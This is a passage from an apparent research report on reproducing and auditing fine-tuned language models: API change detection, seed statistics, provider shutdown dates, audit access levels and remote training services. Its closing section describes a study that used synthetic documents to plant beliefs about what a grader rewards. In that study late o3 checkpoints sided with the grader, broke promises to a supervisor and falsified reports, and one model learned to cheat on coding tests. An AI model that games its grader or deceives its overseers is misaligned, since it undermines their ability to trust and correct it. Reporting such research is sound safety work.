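Outsiders can detect many changes by comparing a model's outputs with a reference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard statistical problem: given two sets of answers, could they have come from the same source? They first measured how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which both have the same token. They then combined the average similarities into one number, the maximum mean discrepancy:

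$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

$\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two reference answers, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ between two API answers, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ between one of each. Suppose that in 50-token answers, two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two API answers also match at 12, and a mixed pair matches at 9. The discrepancy is $12 + 12 - 2 \times 9 = 6$. It would be close to 0 if both sets came from the same model.

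To find out whether a discrepancy of 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculates the discrepancy each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically caught a change about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The changes included watermarks and quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had published. Some differed from the originals as much as a different model would.

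*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later reported less encouraging results. The test's power against quantisation stayed below 20% for smaller models and was usually near 5%, about what chance would produce. The test could also find a large discrepancy between two copies of the same model running on different software. A positive result therefore shows that the outputs differ, but doesn't prove that anyone changed the weights.

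*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheaper and more sensitive test for changes to a model, which works on services that reveal the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The test sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and records their log probabilities. These values fluctuate because of rounding, so the test compares averages over many requests. It can detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, although small LoRA updates are harder to detect. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

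They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models hosted by companies. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services, which they had tracked for a combined 6.9 years. At the average rate of 0.86 changes per service per year, they would have expected about six. Their high threshold may have missed small changes, but the result is good evidence that OpenAI kept those models fairly stable. They did detect a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure, a separate service.

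The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues looks for prompts at which two tokens are practically tied, so that even at a temperature of 0 the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens disappears from the answers, so the method can detect the change without probabilities. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.

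If the weights are public, a stricter check is to run the same prompt on a trusted copy with the same sampling seed and compare the answers token by token. *DiFR* (2025) explains that a shared seed leaves very little room for two correctly run copies to differ. Nobody outside OpenAI has a trusted copy of GPT-4o, so a customer can only compare the model's answers with its earlier ones. Anyone who fine-tunes GPT-4o should save a set of answers on the first day and repeat the same prompts before each later experiment.

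Researchers who use open-weight models through a hosting company face the same risk that a model will change without notice. Of the hosts Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Replicate identifies each model by a hash, a short code calculated from the model's contents, which changes if they do. On other services, researchers have to trust the host or run their own copy.

### What a local researcher should record

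A local researcher can prevent silent changes, but only by keeping a record of what they used.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Hash of the model file, its source and the download date | The publisher may replace or remove the file |
| Versions of the training and testing software | A new version may calculate in a different order |
| Type and number of GPUs | Both affect rounding and may affect random numbers |
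| Numerical precision | Lower precision can change the model's answers |
| The full order of the training examples | The seed may give another order on other hardware |
| Temperature, batch size and number of answers in each test | All three affect the score or its uncertainty |

Michaelov and colleagues also recommend keeping a copy of the model, if the licence allows others to receive it.

There is strong evidence for recording which hardware a run used. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that answers can differ between types of GPU even when the weights, prompts and software are identical and the temperature is 0. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is worst in models that reason at length before answering, because an early rounding difference can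 change the reasoning that follows and the final answer.

The effect of reducing a model's precision depends on the size of the reduction. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the test readily distinguished 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a model from the 32-bit original, but often failed to distinguish the 16-bit version. A researcher who tests a 4-bit copy of a published model may therefore get a noticeably different score. Fraser and colleagues trained their open-weight models in 4-bit form, so repeating their work at 16 bits could change the results.

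Most of these measurements concern text generation, so they don't show how much a new GPU would change a misalignment score after retraining. Recording the hardware takes almost no effort, though, and without that record nobody can investigate the question later.

### Randomness during testing

A model can refuse a request once and comply the next time, even if its weights never change. Fraser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama model to insult Asian students. In one answer the model rebuked the user, and in another it called the students enemies of the nation. When they ran the whole safety test five times on the same model, scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

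Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation, but the test may then miss harmful answers that people see when they use the model at ordinary settings. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0. Sampling several answers to each question at a realistic temperature is usually better.

More testing can't compensate for too few training runs. If a researcher trains $n$ models with different seeds and tests each one $k$ times, the uncertainty in the average score is

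$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{test}}^2 / k}{n}}$$

where SE is the standard error, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the spread between models and $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ is the spread between tests of the same model. Suppose these are 4 and 2 percentage points. Testing one model 100 times gives a standard error of 4.0 points, while testing five models once each gives 2.0.

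### How many seeds a study needs

Suppose a researcher trains five models on insecure code, changing only the seed, and they give misaligned answers 14%, 17%, 21%, 22% and 26% of the time. The average is 20%. The squared distances from it are 36, 9, 1, 4 and 36, which add up to 86, so the standard deviation is $s = \sqrt{86/4} \approx 4.6$ points. The 95% confidence interval for the average is

$$20 \pm t \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 20 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{4.6}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 20 \pm 5.8$$

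The factor $t$ accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only a few runs. If the standard deviation stayed the same, the margin would depend on the number of seeds as follows.

| Seeds | $t$ | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | ±41.7 |
| 3 | 4.30 | ±11.5 |
| 5 | 2.78 | ±5.8 |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±3.3 |
| 20 | 2.09 | ±2.2 |

A researcher can learn almost nothing about the average result from two seeds, because two numbers give a very poor estimate of the spread. Going from two seeds to five helps a great deal, and each extra run after that helps less.

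Comparing two datasets takes more runs, since both averages are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ points at the usual 5% threshold, a researcher needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{\Delta^2} + 1$$

seeds for each dataset. With $s = 4.6$, a difference of 10 points takes about 5 seeds per dataset and a difference of 5 points about 15. Five is therefore a sensible minimum for large effects, but it's too few for a study of a safety method that reduces harm only slightly, since a change of seed alone moved the harmfulness score of Fraser and colleagues' Llama model from 0.73 to 0.82.

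The cost of repeated runs can be a serious obstacle on a provider's service. At the price Fraser and colleagues paid for a GPT-4o-mini run on Dolly, five seeds for each of two similar datasets would cost about $380, and a larger model would cost more. They suggest that reviewers consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models.

An average can also be the wrong summary if a model becomes misaligned with some seeds and not at all with others. In that case the researcher should report how many runs showed the effect. If none of $n$ runs did, the true share of runs that would show it could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

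$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

When no run shows an effect, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runs that would show it is 78% for two seeds, 45% for five and 26% for ten. Schreiber and Goldstein found no misalignment in an open-weight model with either of two seeds, but the same recipe might still have produced it in most other runs.

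## Whether others can obtain and check the trained model

Someone who doubts a fine-tuning result will usually want to ask the trained model new questions. If the author fine-tuned an open-weight model, they can publish the trained model for anyone to download. An author who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API can publish almost everything except the trained model, which OpenAI will shut down on January 14, 2027.

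### What an author can hand over

A researcher who trains through a provider's API can give readers the training file, the settings, the service's record of the job and the model's saved answers. Costa and Vicente, for example, have published the code and data for their study of persona-model collapse. Readers can check such files for mistakes in the analysis or odd training examples. If they distrust the scoring, they can have another judge score the same answers.

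However, saved answers cover only the questions the researchers asked. Costa and Vicente measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions. A reader who wants to know whether the same model would sabotage a spreadsheet has to run the model.

Providers make it difficult for others to obtain and check a fine-tuned model. OpenAI has a command that grants permission to use a fine-tuned checkpoint, but it seems meant for sharing between projects within one organisation. Microsoft lets customers copy a fine-tuned checkpoint to another region or subscription, but only within the same tenant, which is normally a single organisation's account. The recipient can train the copy further and keep using it after the owner deletes the original. Two teams at one university could share a model this way, but someone at another university who wanted to check their work couldn't get a copy.

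When others can't query a trained model directly, its author can run a critic's prompts for them or build a small website that passes questions to the model. Both depend on the author's goodwill and budget. The critic also has to trust the author, whose work they are checking, to send back answers from the right model.

With an open-weight model, the author can publish the full trained weights or, after LoRA training, just the adapter. Readers can then ask the trained model anything, record its activations, or train it further to see whether a repair removes the flaw. They can also vary the strength of the author's training by putting a factor $s$ in front of the added matrices:

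$$W' = W + s\,\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Multiplying the weight changes from fine-tuning by $s$ gives the original model at $s = 0$ and the published one at $s = 1$. Testing values in between shows whether misalignment grows steadily with the size of the change or appears suddenly. A customer of OpenAI's API can't run this test, even on their own fine-tuned model.

Some readers can't run the models they download. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen3-235B takes up about 470 gigabytes, so it needs at least six processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Readers also can't download an adapter unless its author publishes it. Costa and Vicente's paper offers code and data but doesn't mention weights, so a reader who wants to test their Qwen models may have to ask for the weights.

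### OpenAI's shutdown timetable

In May 2026 OpenAI emailed customers that it was winding down fine-tuning. According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats. That doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how fine-tuning on insecure code changes a model, though it may be enough for businesses.

The table combines the dates in OpenAI's *Deprecations* with later changes.

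| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Training by organisations that have never fine-tuned a model on the service |
| July 2, 2026 | Training by organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| October 23, 2026 | o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano |
| December 15, 2026 (originally January 6, 2027) | All new self-serve fine-tuning jobs |
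| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with their fine-tuned versions |

In mid-November, OpenAI still gave January 6, 2027 as the date when active customers would no longer be able to start fine-tuning jobs. On December 4, *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), from the technology site Digital Matters, quoted an OpenAI notice that moved the cutoff earlier and gave the new date as December 15. Researchers who had planned a last round of experiments for the holidays now have three fewer weeks to start them.

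According to OpenAI, customers can keep using the models they have already trained until it shuts down the base model. The company announced the January 14 shutdown on October 14, 2026, giving three months' notice, although its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline.

The October shutdown has already removed o4-mini, which OpenAI's customers used for reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI will shut down the models behind several of the best-known studies in January. Fraser and colleagues trained the version of GPT-4o-mini that is due to be shut down, and Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. After that, nobody will be able to query those trained models through OpenAI's standard API.

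OpenAI says that "in some cases" developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and tells them to contact its sales team. An author with enough money might keep a fine-tuned model running this way, if OpenAI agrees and the arrangement covers fine-tuned models. Outsiders would still have to go through the author to use it.

### Checking a GPT-4.1 result

Costa and Vicente's May 2026 paper reports that GPT-4.1's alignment score fell from 93.3 to 41.9 after the model was trained on insecure code. How a reader can check this finding on OpenAI's service depends on when they try.

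| Check | Early December 2026 | January 7, 2027 | January 15, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train GPT-4.1 on the same data | Active customers only, until December 15 | No | No |
| Question Costa and Vicente's trained model | Only through them | Only through them | No |
| Question the original GPT-4.1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score answers with GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rerun the analysis on the published data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

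In early December, a reader at an organisation that still has training access can upload the insecure code, copy the published settings and train their own version. A reader who had never used the service had at most the first six days of May to do this, and possibly no time, depending on the day the paper came out.

The reader also needs to decide in advance what would count as agreement. Costa and Vicente report a standard error of 2.6 points for the score of 41.9. If the reader's test is equally noisy, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

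$$\sqrt{2.6^2 + 2.6^2} \approx 3.7$$

Two tests of the same model would fall within about 7 points of each other 95% of the time. A score of 47 would agree well with the paper, but 80 would need an explanation. Two separately trained models could differ by more than 7 points, so a replication needs several training seeds. It also needs models trained on secure code as a control.

By January 7 the reader can't train GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's service under either the old or the new cutoff. The reader can still test the original model to confirm the starting score of 93.3. If Costa and Vicente have kept their fine-tuned versions, they can run the reader's questions on them for one more week. This is the last good opportunity for any author of a GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 study to collect and publish answers to a much wider set of questions.

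On January 15 readers have only the files. They can recalculate the published figures and read the saved answers, but if they think the eight questions gave a misleading picture, they cannot try others.

The January shutdown also affects the open-weight half of the study, because Costa and Vicente used GPT-4o to score the answers of all their models, including the Qwen ones. A reader who retrains Qwen3 in February will need a different judge, and a lower score could mean either a worse model or a stricter judge. Researchers could reduce this problem by having GPT-4o and an open-weight model score the same set of answers before January 14, so that others can later convert between the two scales.

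### Where researchers can still train closed models

Microsoft's customers have more time. Under the schedule Microsoft published in June 2026, existing customers can train GPT-4.1 until at least April 14, 2027 and use the resulting models until October 14, 2027. The dates for GPT-4o and o4-mini are within two weeks of these. Microsoft has also postponed its deadlines. In February, a Microsoft employee writing as davevoutila (2026) promised in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that customers could train GPT-4o only until the end of September 2026 and use the trained models until March 2027.

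A reader with a Microsoft account who was already a fine-tuning customer could therefore still test Costa and Vicente's claim after OpenAI's shutdown. This would be a replication rather than a repeat of the same run, because Microsoft trains with LoRA on its own service and may use different defaults. Microsoft plans to retire the original GPT-4.1 on October 14, 2026, a year before the fine-tuned versions, so the reader might be able to train the model but not measure it before training. The best comparison would then be a version trained on secure code.

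Some newer closed models can also be fine-tuned, with restrictions. *Showing tag results for reinforcement fine-tuning*, a page of Microsoft's developer blog, reports that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 reached "gated GA" in May 2026, which means general availability for customers whom Microsoft approves. GPT-5 dates from August 2025. OpenAI is shutting it down on its own API on December 11, 2026, and Microsoft is scheduled to keep it until February 6, 2027.

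Reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 also can't substitute for the insecure-code experiment, because a researcher would have to write a grader that rewards security holes instead of giving the model insecure code to copy. If the model became misaligned, the result would be interesting, but it would be about a different kind of training.

Google and Amazon are the other main options for fine-tuning closed models. Tessl reports that after OpenAI's announcement, customers could still fine-tune Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI and Claude on Amazon's Bedrock. Researchers can therefore still study fine-tuned closed models, but if they change provider, they have to establish each finding again on a new model, and the new provider can also set a shutdown date.

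### What auditors can learn at each level of access

Auditors of AI systems have argued for years about how much access they need. The best-known case for more access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, from grey-box access, which adds some internal information, and white-box access, which covers everything inside the model, including its weights. It also discusses "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and similar records.

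An auditor who can see only a model's outputs needs a working model and enough money to ask it many questions. If they ask $n$ questions and every answer is acceptable, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate of bad answers is below about $3/n$, so 300 acceptable answers put it below 1%. But this bound applies only to questions like the ones they asked. The repaired models in *Conditional misalignment*, for example, misbehaved mainly on prompts that resembled their old training data. Someone who had seen the training file would have known to try such prompts, so records can be useful even to an auditor who never sees the weights.

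Partial access to a model's internals helps with rare behaviour. Suppose a harmful answer begins with three tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. The probability that an answer starts this way is

$$0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.0001$$

If a trained model gives a particular harmful answer about once in 10,000 samples, an auditor who can only read answers would have to sample about 10,000 of them to see it once. If the service reveals the probability of any token the auditor chooses, the auditor can calculate the probability of that answer directly. Many services reveal probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which may not include the harmful ones. An auditor who can also read activations can look for internal signs of a flaw, but needs the same measurements from the original model to know what training changed.

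An auditor with the full weights can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt would most increase the probability of a harmful answer, and repeat this until the model produces one. They can also fine-tune the model lightly to see whether a behaviour that seems to have gone comes back. Casper and colleagues list stronger attacks, better interpretation and fine-tuning as the main advantages of white-box access. To use these methods on a fine-tuned model, an auditor needs the weights from before and after training, suitable hardware, and people with the relevant expertise.

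*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because a system's outputs are concrete evidence about that particular system. Auditors can use the same tests regardless of the model's internals, and they can ask new questions instead of relying on records of past behaviour. The paper adds that black-box access avoids some of the risks of stronger access, and that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice.

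Testing a model through its provider's service is better suited to auditing a finished product than to studying fine-tuning. An auditor wants to know what a chatbot's users will see, including the effect of any filters. A researcher who fine-tunes a model on insecure code wants to know how the training changed the model, but tests through the provider's service measure the model and its filters together.

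Otherwise the two papers are compatible, since outputs can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient. Both arguments are reasons not to rely on GPT-4.1 studies after January 14. Readers of those studies never had the white-box access that Casper and colleagues recommend, and once the models shut down, they won't have the black-box access that *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats as the minimum. Saved answers can't replace that access because readers can't ask the model follow-up questions.

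### What publishing the weights doesn't guarantee

Services can also stop offering open-weight models. Microsoft's June 2026 schedule set retirement dates of July 13 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and August 1 for the copy of Qwen3.5-397B that Microsoft offered through Fireworks. Costa and Vicente trained both models. A researcher who relied on Microsoft for either would have had to find another host or run the model themselves, and Qwen3.5-397B takes up almost 800 gigabytes at 16 bits. This is inconvenient, but much less serious than the GPT-4.1 shutdown, because anyone who has saved the files can still run the models.

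Publishers can also withdraw the files, so an author who publishes only an adapter relies on someone else to keep the base model available. The author can keep a private copy for their own use, but a restrictive licence may stop them from sharing it with readers. An author who has deliberately trained a model to be harmful may also have good reasons not to publish the adapter, but could still allow an independent check by giving it to named researchers on request.

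Even with the complete weights, a reader can't tell how the author trained the model. An adapter contains no record of the examples used to train it. An author who reports training for one epoch on insecure code might also have added a few hundred violent conversations, or trained ten models and published the worst. The reader can check whether the model has an unusually low loss on the published examples compared with similar unpublished ones. If it does, the author probably trained it on the published examples, but may have used other data too.

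Retraining from the published data is a better test, although an honest rerun rarely gives identical weights, because of rounding. The author can make a stricter check possible by training with deterministic software and publishing frequent checkpoints, along with the exact batches used between them. The reader then picks a stretch of the run at random, starts from the checkpoint before it, trains on the listed batches using the same type of hardware, and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If a fraction $f$ of the stretches don't match the author's account, the chance of catching at least one in $k$ random checks is roughly

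$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

If a tenth of the run were misreported, 20 checks would catch it 88% of the time. Donaghy and colleagues' method, developed for pretraining, would even let the reader run the checks on a different type of processor from the author's. But no check of this kind can show how many other models the author trained and discarded.

One advantage of a provider's API is that the provider, not the author, creates the record of a fine-tuning job. OpenAI's record identifies the uploaded file and the starting model, so it could in principle confirm that an author trained GPT-4.1 on the data they describe. But readers see only the copy the author chooses to publish, and would need OpenAI's help to confirm that it is genuine.

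## Arrangements between a provider API and local training

A researcher choosing between OpenAI's API and their own machine is deciding both who holds the model's weights and who runs the hardware. People often confuse these two questions because the same party does both in the most familiar arrangements. OpenAI keeps GPT-4.1's weights and trains the model on processors it controls, while a researcher who trains Qwen locally has both the weights and the processors. But a company can also train an open-weight model for customers who lack suitable hardware and let them download the trained weights. A developer can also let selected outsiders experiment on a model while keeping its weights inside the company.

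The phrase "fine-tuned through an API" therefore doesn't reveal whether anyone outside the company can hold the trained model.

Some companies both release open-weight models and offer managed training. Thinking Machines Lab released its own model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that the full weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and that customers can also train the model on Tinker, the company's managed training service. Customers who don't want to use Tinker can download Inkling and train it elsewhere.

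Renting a processor from a cloud company is the simplest way to separate the two questions. The researcher installs their own software and controls almost everything a local researcher controls.

### How Tinker divides the work

Thinking Machines launched Tinker in October 2025, and the company ended the waiting list that December. The researcher writes the training program and runs it on an ordinary computer, while the service does the heavy calculations on its GPUs. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes four functions that connect the two. In an insecure-code experiment, they would work like this:

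1. The researcher's program turns each coding request and its insecure answer into tokens. It gives the request's tokens a weight of 0 and the answer's tokens a weight of 1, so that the model learns only the answer.
2. The program sends a batch of examples with the function `forward_backward`. The service runs the model, calculates the loss and the gradients, and returns the log probability of each target token.
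3. The program calls `optim_step` with a learning rate, and the service updates the adapter.
4. The program repeats these steps with the next batch. Whenever the researcher wants to test the model or keep a copy, it calls `sample` or `save_state`.

The training loop is in the researcher's own code, so the researcher controls many of the settings that OpenAI hides. They set the actual learning rate at every step, and therefore its schedule. They also choose the order of the examples and can stop after any batch. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't get checkpoints from within GPT-4o's first epoch, but a Tinker customer could save one every five steps with a single line of code.

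The researcher can also write a new loss function. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* lists Tinker's built-in losses for supervised and reinforcement learning. Tinker also has a slower method for any other loss that can be calculated from the tokens' log probabilities, such as DPO.

The service never receives the new loss function itself. According to Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions*, it first sends the log probabilities $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_T$ to the researcher's computer. That computer calculates the loss $L$ and how fast it changes with each log probability, $g_t = \partial L / \partial \ell_t$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the model's trainable weights $\theta$ is

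$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \, \nabla_\theta \ell_t$$

The researcher's computer sends back only the numbers $g_t$. The service then trains on the simpler loss $\sum_t g_t \ell_t$, holding each $g_t$ constant, which gives the same gradient. For example, suppose the loss for a single token is $\ell^2$ and $\ell = -2$. The slope of $\ell^2$ there is $-4$, so the service uses the loss $-4\ell$, which has the same slope. With the extra exchange, training takes 1.5 times as much computation and up to three times as long.

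Costa and Vicente trained their Qwen models on Tinker, where a researcher could add the second loss term they proposed for protecting a model's characters and set its strength directly.

### What Tinker fixes

According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the service trains only LoRA adapters, so a researcher can't use it to test whether full-weight training causes more emergent misalignment than LoRA. The company believes that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many uses, but that claim is about learning the intended task and may not hold for side effects.

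Researchers can choose the adapter's rank and the seed for its starting values. According to Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.LoraConfig*, they can also switch training on or off for three groups of layers: the attention layers, the layers that process each token separately, and the final layer that produces token probabilities. The optimiser is always a version of Adam. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers can't change the scaling constant $\alpha$, which is 32 by default. Someone trying to copy Schreiber and Goldstein's recipe, with rank 32 and $\alpha = 64$, would therefore get an adapter scaled by 1 instead of 2.

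A custom loss in Tinker receives log probabilities but no activations, so Tinker, like OpenAI's service, can't run concept ablation fine-tuning. A researcher who only wants to measure activations can download the adapter after training and load it into a copy of the base model, if they have enough hardware to run it.

### Models, downloads and repeatability

Tinker started with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. By October 2026 Thinking Machines had added more than 20 others, including Inkling and models from the DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Nemotron and GPT-OSS families. They ranged from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Thinking Machines has since added Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that is now the largest on the service. Tinker's customers can train some of the strongest open-weight models without owning a GPU.

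Tinker customers can download their trained weights as an adapter or as a complete model with the adapter merged in, as Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains. The owner of a run can also publish a checkpoint for other users to load, or upload it to Hugging Face with one command.

Checkpoints for continuing a run are larger than those for prompting the model. An example in Thinking Machines' *tinker checkpoint* lists 306 megabytes for the first kind and 102 for the second. The threefold difference is consistent with Adam keeping two running averages for every weight it trains, which the run needs in order to resume exactly. Storage is free up to 100 gigabytes or 100 checkpoints, whichever comes first. Researchers running a study like that of Rao and colleagues, with about 420 checkpoints, would have to pay for storage or delete files as they went.

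Runs on Tinker are less repeatable than runs on a local machine. The researcher can fix the data order and the adapter's starting values, but Thinking Machines controls the software and the GPUs. The company updates Tinker without pausing customers' runs, and in its first year it moved the service to newer GPUs twice. This is convenient for most customers, but a run could finish on a different software version from the one it started on, and a researcher who repeats it six months later may get different rounding.

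Thinking Machines also retires models. In *Model Deprecations*, it advises customers not to rely too heavily on any one model and says it aims to give notice before removing one. Researchers who have saved both the adapter and the base model can continue their work elsewhere.

Thinking Machines promises never to train on customers' content, though it still receives their training examples.

### Baseten's version

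Loops, a service from the AI model hosting company Baseten, has the same basic functions as Tinker and also lets customers download checkpoints. According to Baseten's *Training client*, each update returns the average loss and the size of the gradient, which can help a researcher spot an unstable run. Baseten's *Loss functions* lists a built-in version of DPO, still in beta.

Some models on Loops don't support every training method, so a researcher should check before choosing one. The long-context version of GLM 5.3, for instance, doesn't support the standard supervised loss or DPO, so a researcher couldn't use it for the usual insecure-code experiment.

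Baseten provides a client compatible with Tinker's, and Twinkle's *Tinker Client* shows how to send Tinker-style training code to a different server. If two services offer the same base model, a researcher can run nearly the same program on both to see whether a finding holds on different software and hardware.

### Remote access to a model's internals

Managed training services help researchers who can't afford to train a large model. Researchers who want to study activations have a similar problem, because they need enough hardware to load the whole model. The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led by Northeastern University and funded by the National Science Foundation, loads open-weight models on shared computers and lets researchers examine them remotely.

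A researcher uses NDIF's software library, NNsight, to write a short program that specifies points in the model, such as the output of layer 40, and what to do there. The program might record the activations, replace them with activations from another prompt, or add a vector to them. NDIF runs the program along with the model and sends back only the values the researcher asked to save. Several researchers can share one loaded copy of the model because each program changes only its own run.

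Doing the calculations on the server can save a lot of downloading. Costa and Vicente recorded 4,096 numbers at each of 94 layers for 1,000 characters, about 385 million numbers in total, or 770 megabytes at 16 bits each. With remote access to a suitable model, a researcher could calculate the participation ratios on the server and download only 94 numbers.

The European counterpart, eDIF, uses the same software on a GPU cluster at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Its developers reported a pilot with 16 researchers in 2025, on models including GPT-2 and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The service was mostly stable, but users waited a long time to download activations, and some jobs stopped partway through.

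These facilities mainly host published models, which is a problem for someone who wants to inspect a model they have fine-tuned. LoRA offers a way round it. For an input $x$ to one of the model's matrices, the fine-tuned model calculates

$$W'x = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

The host already computes $Wx$, so the researcher's program can add the adapter's term at each adapted layer. In principle, a researcher with no GPU could train an adapter on Tinker and study its effects on NDIF. NDIF would have to host the same base model and accept the adapter's matrices, which can be large for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

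Researchers can't use NDIF or eDIF to study GPT-4o, because both need the model's weights. Outsiders who want to examine a closed model beyond what its API allows need the developer's cooperation.

### Inside one of OpenAI's training runs

The clearest recent example of such cooperation is a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for deception. Højmark and colleagues studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader instead of doing what its developers want. OpenAI published a short account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, alongside the full paper in July 2026.

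This is hard to measure, because both kinds of model behave well when the grader rewards good behaviour. The researchers separated them by giving a model false beliefs about what the grader rewards. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that describe a fictional world. In one version, OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer loops. In the other version, the preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each version and gave both copies the same coding tasks. Their basic measure is

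$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model uses a feature $f$, such as list comprehensions. $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$ in the documents, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that a competing authority, such as the user, prefers the alternative. If a model uses list comprehensions in 80% of its answers when the grader prefers them and in 30% when the user does, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour.

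The competing authority is essential. In early tests without one, models trained on documents about one authority's taste assumed that the others shared it. A model might then have used list comprehensions to please the user, and the researchers would have mistaken this for an attempt to please the grader.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and had no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 models, one for each combination of three coding habits, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. All 144 models used full fine-tuning. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much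 less.

The researchers then used documents about honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it needs that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often models from an early and a late checkpoint broke the promise.

| Fictional preferences | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
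| Grader rewards honesty, OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

A test in which the model had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern. So the late model's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose motives they knew more about. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most tests, though the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four comparisons between the user and the grader. Redwood Research, another safety group, supplied a gpt-oss-120b model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. That model's average grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points,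 compared with 33 for the original model.

The main weakness is that all the o3 checkpoints come from one reinforcement learning run, so nobody knows whether another run would show the same trend. The researchers also trained only one model per combination of settings. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller open-weight model, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. The five training sets shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger, but it would have to be far larger to explain a gap of 78 points.

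### What outsiders could and couldn't have done

No public API would have allowed the o3 experiments. A customer might have put the fictional documents into the format OpenAI's service accepts, but OpenAI has never offered customers o3's intermediate checkpoints. Fine-tuning the finished model couldn't have shown how its behaviour changed during reinforcement learning.

Apollo's researchers relied on Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, who led the company's side of the project and carried out most of the training. With this kind of access, outside researchers may work jointly with the developer's staff without ever holding the weights.

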